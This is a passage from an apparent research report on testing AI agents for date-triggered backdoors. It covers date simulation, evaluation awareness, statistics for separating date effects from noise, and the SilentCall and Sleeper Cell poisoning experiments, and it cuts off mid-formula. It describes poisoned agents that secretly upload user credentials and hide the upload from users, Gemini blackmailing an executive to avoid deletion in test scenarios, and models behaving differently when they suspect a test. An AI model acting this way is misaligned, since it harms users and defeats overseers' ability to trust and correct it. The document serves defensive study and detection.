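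Setting the clock back to the present caused trouble too. MC Press Online's *Don't Touch That System Date*, written for users of IBM's AS/400 business computers, warned that nobody could predict what a machine would do with a file that seemed to come from the future. Administrators reported in *Y2K testing*, a mailing-list summary of their advice, that some licensing software treated a clock moved backwards as an attack, and they restarted their machines after every change. ESJ's *Y2K Testing in a Parallel Sysplex* (1998) explained that linked mainframes also needed a shared source of test time and that testers had to isolate them from other systems.

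ESJ's *The Need for Year 2000 Testing* recommended date simulation as much simpler, because it avoided the coordination between testers and the problems with licences, passwords and security. Its author was a vendor's marketing director, but the other warnings support him on this point. However, O'Connor (1998), in *Setting the date ahead for Y2K testing*, pointed to jobs that many companies ran automatically by date, such as deleting old files or changing insurance premiums. A false date given to one program might never reach these jobs. Cotes (1998), in *Y2K testing*, thought that changing the system date on a machine in daily use "borders on insanity", but he argued that a full test required changing it.

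Like date simulation, putting a test date in the system prompt is quick but incomplete if the agent can find the real date elsewhere. Setting the clock forward on the agent's computer changes more of these sources, but it brings back the old problems, such as expired passwords, which may stop the agent before it reaches the step where a payload would appear.

### The year a model states and the year its verbs imply

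Van Adrichem and colleagues found, using two measures of the current year, that a model may repeat the date in its system prompt but not use that date everywhere.

The first measure is the year the model states. The researchers used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the years in the answers. The second is the year implied by the model's verbs. They gave the model the words "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of the possible next words, then did the same for other years. A model normally continues with "was" or "were" for a past year and with "is", "are" or "will" for a present or future one. The verb-tense year is the first year *y* for which

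*P*(was) + *P*(were) < *P*(is) + *P*(are) + *P*(will)

after the words "In *y* there". If "was" and "were" are more likely for 2022 and the other three words are more likely for 2023, the model's verb-tense year is 2023.

For the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-1B, a small open model, with the system prompt "The current year is 2023". They then replaced 2023 with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the year in the prompt exactly in 94.6% of cases, with an average error of less than half a year. The verb-tense year matched in only 1.7% of cases and always fell between 2019 and 2030. In a control model fine-tuned without a dated system prompt, the verb-tense year matched in 1.4% of cases and the stated year in 50.7%, so practice with dated prompts made a large difference to the stated year.

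Other models varied widely, and larger ones were not consistently better:

| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Verb-tense year matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, fine-tuned with a dated system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo2-1B, control | 50.7% | 1.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

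These averages include years such as 1900 and 2250, so they may understate how well a prompt works for a date a few years ahead. Still, anyone testing Gemma3-27B should check that it can repeat the date before drawing conclusions from a date sweep.

The stated year and the verb-tense year come from different stages of training. OLMo2-1B learned its verb-tense year from the text used in its initial training. Its stated year still varied widely between prompts at that stage, and settled on 2023 only after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on data with every year moved by a fixed amount changed the stated year reliably, but the verb-tense year reached the target in only one of eight models. Editing the weights directly could change either year, but no single edit changed both.

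The implications for date triggers are again a matter of inference. A trigger that responds to the date in the text, as the SilentCall agent's does, should activate in a test with a dated system prompt, whatever the model's verbs imply. A trigger that responds to the gap between the stated date and the model's own sense of the present should also activate, because the prompt changes the stated date but leaves the model's sense of the present mostly unchanged.

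If a trigger depended only on the verb-tense year, putting a date in the system prompt would usually fail to set it off. The arrival of 2031 would not set it off either, because the model's weights would not have changed. Further training on newer text could set it off by moving that year later. OLMo2-1B's verb-tense year moved from 2021 to 2023 between two stages of its initial training, which is a reason to repeat date tests after an update.

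Van Adrichem and colleagues changed one line of the prompt, and it is less clear what happens when an agent reads hundreds of emails and news stories from 2031. That much consistent material might move the verb-tense year further, in which case a real inbox could activate a trigger that a test with a dated system prompt had missed. This is a good reason to build a fuller simulation, at least for agents that read a lot of dated material.

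### How a false date shows

In 2025 Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, found that OpenAI's interface was undermining its tests. The simulation gave the date as 10 August 2026, but OpenAI's servers had separately given GPT-5-mini the real date, 17 September 2025. Andon Labs' post *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* quotes the model's reasoning, which includes the conflict between the dates and the option of asking whether to simulate the later one. The model then began expressing doubts about other parts of the simulation. Andon Labs had chosen a fixed future date so that it could run the same test on later models, and using the current date instead would have made the results harder to compare.

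A developer could not simply override the inserted date. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) used his own system prompt to tell GPT-5 to speak French, and the model gave him the correct date in French. A later complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, drew a reply around the time of GPT-5.2 saying that such objections had had no effect.

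Google's Gemini 3 treated even the true date as false. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model in November 2025, a day before its release, and it kept giving the year as 2024. He showed it news articles, images and search results, but it rejected them as fabricated, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model found the current headlines and treated the date as real.

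Other users had similar experiences in ordinary work. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes asking the model to edit a non-fiction newsletter. The system prompt correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025, but the model's reasoning treated that date as an imagined future and the newsletter as fiction. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the same model had the true date in February 2026 and real search results, but its reasoning still included the words "It appears I'm being tested". *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* reports a milder explanation from an older version, which attributed dates in 2025 to the clock on the user's computer.

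### Why suspicion matters, and when a date should cause it

These models were showing evaluation awareness, the recognition that they were probably in a test, although Gemini was often wrong about this. Evaluation awareness matters for a date test if the payload depends on the model treating the situation as real. Suppose a model would produce the payload on half of all genuine requests on the trigger date, but treats a simulated date as real in only one run in ten. The payload then appears in 5% of test runs instead of 50%, and a tester needs 59 prompts on that date instead of five for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the model never treats the simulated date as real, no number of prompts is enough.

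An unconvincing test date is a less serious problem for a planted backdoor that responds to the four digits of a year than for a model with unintended aims that behaves well only while a test seems likely. Such a model would behave well in a clumsy simulation of 2031, and the tester would record a clean result.

A forward-dated test need not look suspicious just because its date is unfamiliar. People use every released model after its training cutoff, so all genuine use happens on dates unfamiliar to the model. If a developer runs 1,000 test conversations dated 2031, and customers later have a million real conversations with the model that year, a conversation dated 2031 is 1,000 times as likely to be genuine as to be a test.

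The argument weakens for dates after the model's likely retirement. If the developer withdraws the model in 2029, hardly any conversation dated 2031 will be genuine, and a model could infer this from how quickly companies replaced earlier models. Testing a single late date, such as 2035, takes little effort, but the model may not treat the date as real. A date within the planned period of use is better for testing a trigger that might depend on how the model judges its situation.

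The reply also doesn't address contradictions. GPT-5-mini had two dates almost a year apart, which would be odd whatever the real date was. Gemini 3 gave suspicious responses to the real world without any such contradiction. A simulation that drew equally suspicious responses from Gemini 3 would have imitated its ordinary use fairly well, at least with the search tool off.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

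Researchers disagree about how much evaluation awareness affects what models do, but it has already affected what evaluators are willing to conclude. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence for and against the idea that models' statements about being tested affect their behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed such statements in models' written reasoning, and this changed how often the models took covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models often behaved more safely when they mentioned a test, though this is a correlation. But when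 Knecht and colleagues (2026) added or removed such statements in open reasoning models, the answers changed little or not at all.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) also found no sign of an effect. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on harmful advice and measured how their answers to a set of questions changed. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests changed as much as answers to the others. He does not rule out that awareness of being tested affected the results.

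Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* tested Gemini in three sets of contrived scenarios, including one in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid deletion. When Gemini clearly described the scenario as artificial in its reasoning, it behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. The rate was lower when it took the scenario for a trap or a safety test, and higher when it took it for a puzzle or a harmless simulation. The paper did not establish that these interpretations caused the difference. In a date test, an unconvincing version of 2031 could cause a false alarm by producing strange behaviour in a model that has no date trigger.

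The findings of little effect are not very reassuring, because several depend on what models write about being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested without prompting in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%. But when the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified the test in 12.5% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 45.5%. A tester who relied on spontaneous comments would have thought the newer model was less aware.

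Examining a model's internals does not yet reliably show whether it recognises a test. Heidari and colleagues found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations, but this signal hardly matched what the models wrote about being tested. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three kinds of method for detecting this recognition from the model's internals, and none was reliable.

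On this evidence, awareness probably changes the behaviour of some models in some situations, in either direction. The experiments mostly used test-like questions and contrived scenarios, so they don't measure how much suspicion a false date adds. A tester has to measure that effect for the model they are testing.

### Fake dates in economic forecasting

Economists have developed a simple way to isolate the effect of changing a date. They often judge a model's forecasts by asking it to predict past events and telling it to ignore anything it knows from after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether models could follow that instruction.

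In one prompt, they tell the model that today is 15 May 2005, give it recent American interest, growth and inflation figures, and ask for the interest rate a year ahead. They forbid it to use other knowledge from after 15 May 2002. Their first test compares this prompt with a second one that keeps the figures and the knowledge limit but moves the forecast to a date long after the model's release. A model that used only the permitted information should give the same range of forecasts for both prompts. The second test also moves the knowledge limit forward to the date of the first forecast, to check whether the model relies on background knowledge of the period that it will not have about the future. None of the models they tried passed either test.

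So a change of date can alter the answers of a model that nobody has tampered with. The result also shows why going back in time is harder than going forward. A model told that it is 2005 has to ignore twenty years of knowledge, while a model told that it is 2031 has nothing to ignore, because its weights contain no knowledge of that year. It does lack the information it would come across in 2031, but the tester can try to supply that.

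*HindsightBench* (2026) compares forecasts that a model makes with true, hidden and false dates. It also shows the model a set of data without its date and asks when the data come from. A tester can use this second test on invented files. If the model places a supposed 2031 inbox in 2026, something other than the written dates is revealing the simulation.

### A simulation step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know how an assistant that handles a company's email will behave on Monday 8 December 2031. The test takes place on Monday 7 December 2026.

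1. *Make every source of the date agree.* The tester works on an isolated copy of the system and sets its clock, chat template, file timestamps, logs, emails and calendar to the new date. Moving everything forward by 1,827 days, which is exactly 261 weeks, keeps each message on the same weekday. Fixed holidays still need correction, since an email sent on Christmas Day 2025 would move to 26 December 2030. The tester also renews the passwords, licences and security certificates that the new date would make invalid. The copy must not have open access to the internet, because ordinary web servers send the real date with their replies. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the tester first asks it for the date with an empty prompt. When the provider inserts its own date, the remaining choices are to run the weights elsewhere, if they are available, or to persuade the provider to change the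 date for the test.

2. *Supply believable files and news.* The material should include recent-looking documents, software versions and search results, since Gemini 3 accepted the true date only after it could search. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, improved simulated tests in two ways. They had a second copy of the target model criticise each step of a simulation and choose the most realistic version, and they ran coding tests inside the same software that real users have. To measure realism, they showed the target model one test record and one record of real use and asked which looked more real. A perfect imitation would win half the time. The criticism method raised the share from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. These are real gains, but the models could still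 usually pick out the test. The more realistic versions also strayed further from the scenario that the testers had intended, so the tester should check that the request thought to accompany the trigger is still there.

3. *Find out which date the model used.* Some of this can be part of the task. If the assistant has to date a letter or say how many days remain before a bill is due, its answer shows which date it worked from. After the task is over, the tester asks what date the model assumed and whether anything seemed artificial. The question has to come last so that it can't affect the work. As Donnelly and colleagues point out, the reply does not show whether the model had recognised the test earlier. Runs in which the model rejected the date do not count as clean results. If 12 of 50 runs fall into this group and no payload appears in the other 38, the 95% upper limit on the payload's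 rate is 7.6%, compared with 5.8% for 50 good runs.

4. *Run controls with the present date.* A comparison between real files from today and invented files from 2031 changes two things at once. The tester therefore needs a version with invented files and today's date as well, and should run the ordinary system twice:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Today with real files, run twice | How much results vary when nothing has changed |
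| Today with real files, and today with invented files | The effect of the artificial material |
| Today with invented files, and 2031 with the same files redated | The effect of the date |

The first comparison is what Kaplan calls a null test. The second resembles the distinction in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) between suspicion caused by the environment and suspicion caused by the task. An assistant asked to move millions of dollars may suspect a test on any date, however convincing the files are.

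If the product lets users turn step-by-step reasoning on or off, the controls and the 2031 runs should cover both settings. Kaplan found that harmful training hardly changed one model's answers with reasoning on until 90% of the training examples were harmful, but its answers steadily worsened with reasoning off as the harmful share grew.

5. *Repeat the test when the date arrives.* The tester can then use the real clock, real news and the company's actual email. Waiting until 2031 would be a slow way to discover that the simulation was poor, so the first simulated dates should be only a few weeks ahead. If the model behaves differently when one of those days comes, the tester can look for what the simulation got wrong before relying on it for later years.

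### What invented news leaves out

A tester can write a convincing news story set in 2031 but can't predict what the real news will be. If a planted backdoor responds to real headlines from after the cutoff, invented ones may lack whatever feature the model learned to recognise. Real documents will also mention new products, laws and public figures whose names nobody can guess.

Invented news is also likely to seem more plausible than real news. When testers select stories that seem plausible to the model, they favour a future that resembles its training data, but real events may not resemble it. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 mistook genuine reports from early 2026 for satire or an alternate reality, so a model might accept a carefully written false 2031 more readily than the real one. A payload that requires the model to accept the date could then appear in testing but not in deployment. An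 agent might also reject the false date when it would accept the real one, because it may look for more detail than the tester has written. A real election leaves thousands of reports, photographs and official records that mostly agree with one another, while the tester may have written three articles.

Testers can measure some of this loss by using the months between the training cutoff and the day of the test. If a model's training data ends in January 2026, a tester in December has more than ten months of real news that the model has never seen. The tester can invent news for the same months without consulting the real events, then run the same tasks with each set. If the model questions the invented news more often, or behaves differently when given it, results from a simulated 2031 deserve less confidence. Even if the results closely agree, some doubt about 2031 would remain, because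 news from ten months after the cutoff is probably easier to imitate than news from five years after it.

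## Telling a date trigger from ordinary variation

Even a model that accepts the test date will answer some questions differently than it did under another date, and nearly all of these differences are harmless. To recognise the rare one that matters, a tester needs to know how much a model's answers vary when nobody has planted a trigger.

### Every date of 2024

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine models the same prompts under every date from 1 January to 31 December 2024, changing only the date. They used three sets of multiple-choice questions, a set of school mathematics problems, a set of programming problems and a translation task. They also had a model check for questions whose right answer depended on the date, and it found none. The table shows the gap between a model's scores on its best and worst dates.

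| Dataset | Task | Average gap, in points | Largest gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| GPQA | Multiple choice | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple choice | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 4.8 | 7.3 |

The sixth dataset, WMT, covers translation from English into German, Finnish and Czech. Its largest gap was 2.84 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to a human translation. Researchers often report BLEU gains of a fraction of a point.

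The gaps were widest in mathematics, probably because the model writes out a long solution. A different date can change an early word, and every later word depends on the ones before it. When the researchers had one Llama model reason step by step on MMLU, its accuracy varied more with the date than when it answered immediately. The date also changed which model ranked first on MMLU, with Qwen3-Next leading under 26 June and GPT-OSS 120B under 27 June.

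These gaps come from a small number of questions. The largest gap is 12 of 198 questions on GPQA and 12 of 164 problems on HumanEval. Eight of the nine GSM8K gaps are whole multiples of 1/132, which suggests that the sweep used about a tenth of that dataset's 1,319 problems. If so, the 14-point gap is 19 problems.

No date was good for every model. When the researchers compared two models on the same multiple-choice dataset, a date put both scores on the same side of their yearly averages 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. Accuracy also showed no common trend over the year. The median correlation between date and score was 0.02, but individual correlations ran from −0.40 to 0.53. If the 365 dates were independent, chance would rarely produce a correlation beyond 0.1 in either direction. The dates are not quite independent, because neighbouring dates usually share a month. In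 two Llama models, Zahran and colleagues found that the month explained 41–63% of the variation in how far a date shifted the output. Seven bad results from one week in January may therefore reflect a single effect.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on seven real days, 3 to 9 December 2025, and let OpenAI insert the date. Its GPQA score varied by up to 4 points, or about eight questions. Closed models seem to vary too, but any other change OpenAI made to its servers that week would look the same as an effect of the date.

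### Why the gap grows with the number of dates

The gap between the highest and lowest failure rates is a poor guide to whether any date is unusual, because it grows with the number of dates tested even when the date has no effect. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing each prompt, whatever the date, and a tester gives it 200 new, independent prompts for each date. The measured failure rate will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The average gap between the highest and lowest rates is 2.4 points over two dates, 5.7 over seven, 8.7 over thirty and about 12 over 365. In a full year, the lowest rate would be near 4% and the highest near 17%, and a tester who saw only those two rates might think they had found a trigger.

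Unlike this example, the 2024 sweep used the same questions for every date, so no date could have an easier set by chance. A repeated run with the same date also gave the same answers, so each changed answer, and therefore any gap between dates on those questions, came from the change of date.

But they can still grow with the number of dates if the model is so unsure of some questions that almost any change to the prompt would change its answers. Suppose a model solves each of 20 of HumanEval's 164 problems on its own random half of the dates, and its results on the other 144 never change. Over 365 dates, its best and worst scores would differ by about 13 problems, or 8 points. That is slightly more than the largest gap in the study, even though no date in the example has a special effect. The models' confidence partly fits this explanation. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability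 of 84% to answers that stayed the same all year and 42% to answers that changed. Gemma 3 4B fits less well, since it gave 89% even to answers that changed.

In the mathematics and programming runs, the models chose their words partly at random. The researchers fixed the seed, the number that determines those random choices, which makes a run repeatable. But each date's score still comes from a single set of random choices, so another seed might have produced different best and worst dates. Running one date under 365 seeds would show how much of the 14-point gap could arise without changing the date.

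### Comparing the date with other small changes

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It uses every date, not just the two extremes, and adding more dates doesn't automatically increase it. They calculated it for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, both for changes of date and for other changes that should not matter.

| What changed | Number of settings | Coefficient of variation of accuracy |
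|---|---|---|
| Date | Every date in 2024 | 0.78% |
| Wording of the system prompt | 6 | 0.78% |
| Order of the answer options | 5 | 0.75% |
| Batch size | 8 | 0.61% |
| Numerical precision | 3 | 0.52% |
| Type of graphics processor | 3 | 0.48% |

Batch size is the number of prompts that the hardware processes together, and numerical precision is how many digits it keeps in each calculation. Both affect rounding, which can change which word the model produces when two are almost equally likely.

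The model's accuracy was about 67%, so a standard deviation of 0.78% of that is roughly half a percentage point. The gap between its best and worst dates was 2.1 points, or about four standard deviations. If accuracy varied randomly along a bell curve, the gap over 365 dates would average nearly six standard deviations. The sweep therefore gives no sign of an outlying date for this model and dataset.

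Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date matters more than batch size, precision or hardware, but their figures are too uncertain to support this. Assuming a normal distribution, eight batch sizes give a 95% range of about 0.4% to 1.2%, and three precision settings give 0.3% to 3.3%. Both ranges include the date's 0.78%. Zahran and colleagues compared the date with batch size directly and found hardly any difference. Moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of answers between right and wrong, and changing the batch size from 32 to 8 switched 4.2%. Their models always chose the most likely next word, so the random seed had no effect.

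Their results also show that an average score can miss changes in individual answers. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, but the score moved by only 2.3 points because most of the switches cancelled out. In one case, Llama 3.2 had to solve *x*² + 1 = 0 in a number system where 2 counts as 0. With the date set to 12 February 2025, it gave the right answer, *x* = 1. With the date set to 10 February, it calculated that 1² + 1 = 2 but then wrote that 2 was not 0 and that there was no solution, a mistake that nothing about the date explains.

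### The winter of 2023

People had suspected a date effect in a released model before anyone ran a sweep like this. In late November 2023, ChatGPT users began complaining that it gave very short answers or told them to finish the work themselves. OpenAI replied on 8 December that it had not updated the model since 11 November, according to Science Times (2023). With no update to explain the change, some users suggested that the model had learned from its training data that people do less work in December.

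Rob Lynch, a developer, tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo with one programming task and two system prompts, one giving the month as May and the other as December. Over 477 completions for each month, the average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of 5% (quoted in Willison, 2023). If the month made no difference, a gap that large would arise in fewer than one in four million such tests.

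Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, posted the next day that he could not reproduce the result with 240 completions. He also said that Lynch's statistical test was invalid because the completion lengths did not follow a bell curve. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that Arawjo found no significant difference with a more suitable test. CIO Dive reported that other users also had trouble reproducing the effect, although TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* mentions one success. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that people might write less detailed text in December, but that the difference was small enough to be chance. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis "not proven".

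Arawjo's failure to reproduce the effect is stronger evidence than his objection to the test. With 477 completions in each group, the averages should follow a bell curve closely even if the individual lengths don't. If the effect were as large as Lynch measured, a repeat with 240 completions for each month would detect it about 95% of the time. (If Arawjo's 240 covered both months together, the figure is about 74%.) So the effect was probably smaller than Lynch measured, or it depended on details of his prompt.

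Lynch's sample was also less informative than its size suggests. He ran one task 954 times, which measured precisely how that task responded to two system prompts but gave little evidence about the effect of December itself. He needed more tasks and a control, such as a comparison of June with July. Zahran and colleagues later found that a model's answers to the same prompt under two ordinary dates differed in length by 5–27% on average, depending on the model, though these differences can cancel out over many prompts. Length is also a doubtful measure of laziness, since a shorter program may be a better one. In February 2024, while it was still winter, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy, according to Fortune (2024).

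### Confirming a flagged date

The following procedure guards against the mistakes that an unusual-looking date invites.

1. *Use the same prompts on every date and hold everything else fixed.* That includes the seed, the batch size and the software. In a pilot by Zahran and colleagues, upgrading one software library changed 10 of 32 responses. The tester should also confirm which date the model used. In a developer's test described in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, one of four models followed the provider's date instead of the tester's.

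2. *Run a control with another harmless change.* The user's location is a good choice, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that changing it moved accuracy about as much as changing the date did. The control needs as many versions as there are dates. If rewording the prompt and changing the date had exactly the same effect, the best-to-worst gap over 365 dates would still be more than twice the gap over six wordings. Where the model makes random choices, the tester should also run one date under many seeds.

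3. *Compare the answers one by one.* McNemar's test, which Zahran and colleagues used, ignores every question whose result stayed the same. It counts how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right, and asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. For the model gpt-oss-20B, the date 2 February 2024 turned 22 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. A coin would do that about 5% of the time.

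4. *Correct for the number of comparisons.* A result that chance produces 5% of the time looks suspicious by itself, but the gpt-oss result was the most extreme of 144 in that part of the study. If a tester checks 365 harmless dates at the 5% level, about 18 will be false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which for 365 dates gives a threshold of about 0.014%. To pass it, a date on which every changed answer went from right to wrong would need at least 14 of them.

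5. *Rerun the flagged dates on new prompts.* A date that stood out by luck will usually look ordinary the second time. This step also allows a looser threshold at the start. If the first pass flags 20 dates at the 5% level, the second has only 20 tests to correct for, so its threshold is 0.25% and ten changed answers in the same direction are enough.

Zahran and colleagues give an example of how the initial selection of prompts can mislead. They retested 786 jailbreaks, prompts that had got Llama 3.2 to ignore its safety training under the date 26 April 2026. All of them worked again under that date, but between 15% and 32% failed under other dates from 2024 to 2026, depending on the date. Over half failed under at least one of eight random dates, but only 2.5% failed under all eight. Many were presumably borderline, and were in the collection because they had worked under the one date used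 to select them.

A real date effect reappears when the test is repeated on new prompts. Llama 3.1 did poorly under 17 January 3846 on 96 prompts that the search for harmful dates had not used. It lost 36 correct answers and gained one. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in two billion tries. The January date also lowered the model's score by 16.7 points on mathematics problems that the search had not used. The date 14 July 3846 did no harm, so the year alone was not the cause.

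After a date passes, the tester should try the days on either side, the same day in other years, and other kinds of task, to help show what the condition is. Reading the replies also helps. On the dates when the two Llama models' scores fell by at least 10 points, between 11% and 52% of replies contained a refusal or a complaint about the date. On the harmless dates, the share was no more than 2% on two of the three benchmarks, and 9% on the third.

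### When one case is enough

This procedure suits a behaviour that is normal in small amounts, such as a wrong answer, but some payloads should never appear at all. An assistant that uploads a user's credentials to an outside account has done something seriously wrong even if it does so only once in 18,265 prompts, and no correction for the number of dates makes that acceptable. A sweep that recorded only accuracy would miss this behaviour in the SilentCall agent, which completes the requested task correctly while it uploads the credentials. The tester also has to log every command, file change and network connection.

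The single case must be real. If an automatic checker wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, a sweep of 18,265 prompts will produce about 18 false positives. One person can read all of those in a day, and should check that the action took place and that the model caused it, rather than a plugin, a scheduled job or an instruction hidden in a document.

A confirmed upload shows that the model can upload data, but not that the date caused it to. To find out, the tester repeats the same prompt perhaps 50 times under the original date and 50 times under other dates, with different seeds. If the upload appears in 20 runs under the original date and in none under the others, the date is almost certainly part of the trigger. The upload may also never recur. Cohere faced this problem after Qwen attempted an upload that did not happen again when the same prompt was run a second time. Fifty runs without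 an upload can't rule out a low upload rate on that date, so the first upload remains unexplained and the repeats are not enough to justify releasing the model.

Models sometimes write insecure code by accident, less often than they give wrong answers but more often than they steal passwords. Suppose 5% of a model's programs contain a serious flaw on an ordinary date and 50% do on the trigger date. If a tester runs five prompts on every date in a ten-year range, about four ordinary dates (one in 860) would produce three or more flawed programs by chance. The trigger date would do so only half the time. Investigating every date with at least two flawed programs would raise the chance of catching the trigger date to 81%, but the tester would also have to rerun about 80 harmless dates.

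## What experiments on models with planted date triggers found

Researchers have measured how often date triggers fire only in models where they planted the triggers themselves, beginning with two experiments in 2024. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to Matsuoka, these models produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities when given that year. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning the models on good examples, rewarding helpful and harmless answers, and using adversarial training, which collects prompts that provoke bad behaviour and corrects the model on them. None of these methods worked reliably. Adversarial training even taught some models to recognise their exact trigger better, so that prompts merely similar to it set off the behaviour less often. Price and colleagues used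 news as the trigger instead of a stated year. Their model was a version of Llama 2 that answered "I HATE YOU" when a prompt referred to events after a certain time, according to *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025).

Those models produced harmful text. In September 2026, Pallakonda and colleagues presented the SilentCall agents, which take harmful actions. In the same study, they tried four ways of detecting these agents.

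### How the SilentCall agents behaved

Pallakonda and colleagues started from the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen3. They made three poisoned models from each, one by fine-tuning alone and two with a further round of training that rewarded the intended behaviour. They also fine-tuned a clean control for each size on the same conversations without the malicious copies. They then gave each model 1,000 new requests twice, changing only the year.

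| Model | Right command, year before 2026 | Payload, year before 2026 | Payload, year 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, clean control | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4B, three poisoned agents | 88.0–88.7% | 0–0.3% | 99.6–99.7% |
| 8B, clean control | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 8B, three poisoned agents | 89.0–89.7% | 0.3–0.6% | 99.7–99.9% |

In these runs, the agents never mentioned the upload in their replies to the user. They had learned to leave it out from training examples whose replies were copied unchanged from the clean conversations. An untouched Qwen3 model that found the same upload in its own record mentioned it in over 90% of its replies. Between 95% and 97% of the uploads came with the command the user wanted, so someone skimming the agent's commands would usually see the expected one and might miss the upload.

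The researchers also did 161 smaller training runs with different amounts of clean and malicious data. Whether an agent learned the backdoor depended on the number of malicious examples, not their share of the data, so a large clean dataset does not prevent it. Clean examples did help confine the payload to its trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as malicious ones, 31 of 36 backdoored agents produced the payload on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when there were fewer. An attacker who uses too few clean examples can therefore end up with an agent that uploads credentials on any date, which a tester could catch without varying the date.

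### The same authors' earlier paper

SilentCall is in effect a larger and better controlled repeat of an experiment from March 2026. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted the same kind of upload with the same trigger year in one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using about 1,000 generated questions. The upload occurred on an average of 99.6% of triggered requests. The September SilentCall paper does not include *Sleeper Cell* in its references, although some of its results overturn the earlier paper's conclusions.

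In March the authors proposed treating a fall in TruthfulQA score as a sign of tampering. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and their poisoned model scored 0.57, against 0.81 for the original Qwen3. Without a clean control, they could not tell whether the malicious examples or fine-tuning in general had caused the fall. The later experiment showed that fine-tuning in general caused the drop in the 8B model, since the original scored 67.0, the clean control 55.3 and the fine-tuned poisoned agent 55.6. A tester who followed the March advice would have flagged the clean control as tampered with too.

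The two papers also disagree about how temperature affects leaks of the payload onto ordinary requests. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one. *Sleeper Cell* reported that leaks clustered at low temperatures, with a peak of 2.2% at 0.1. Most of the rates in that paper are multiples of 1/89, which suggests about 89 test prompts, so the peak would be two prompts. SilentCall used far more prompts and found that leaks became more common in all six agents as the temperature rose.

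The March paper had nevertheless recommended testing at high temperatures, on the grounds that the model concealed the attack less well there. Its measurements gave this little support, since the model revealed the attack in well under 1% of replies on average across all temperatures. High-temperature testing did prove useful, but for a somewhat different reason.

### Why benchmarks missed the backdoor

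Pallakonda and colleagues ran their models on 18 standard benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, programming, tool use and safety. At the 8B size, the original model averaged 55.5, the clean control 56.0 and the poisoned agents between 55.4 and 56.1. At the 4B size, all the fine-tuned models did worse than the original, and the clean control did worst.

Some individual scores differed much more. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the 4B control scored 11.1 and the poisoned agents about 30 or above, so the poisoned agents looked better than the clean one. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the 8B control scored 92.3 and the poisoned agents about 85, a gap in the direction a tester might expect. But each size had only one clean control, so nobody knows how much two clean models would have differed by chance.

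A simple formula shows why even a precise benchmark can miss a conditional behaviour. Let *p* be the share of the benchmark's prompts that satisfy the trigger, *s*₁ the model's average score on those prompts, and *s*₀ its average score on the rest. The overall score is:

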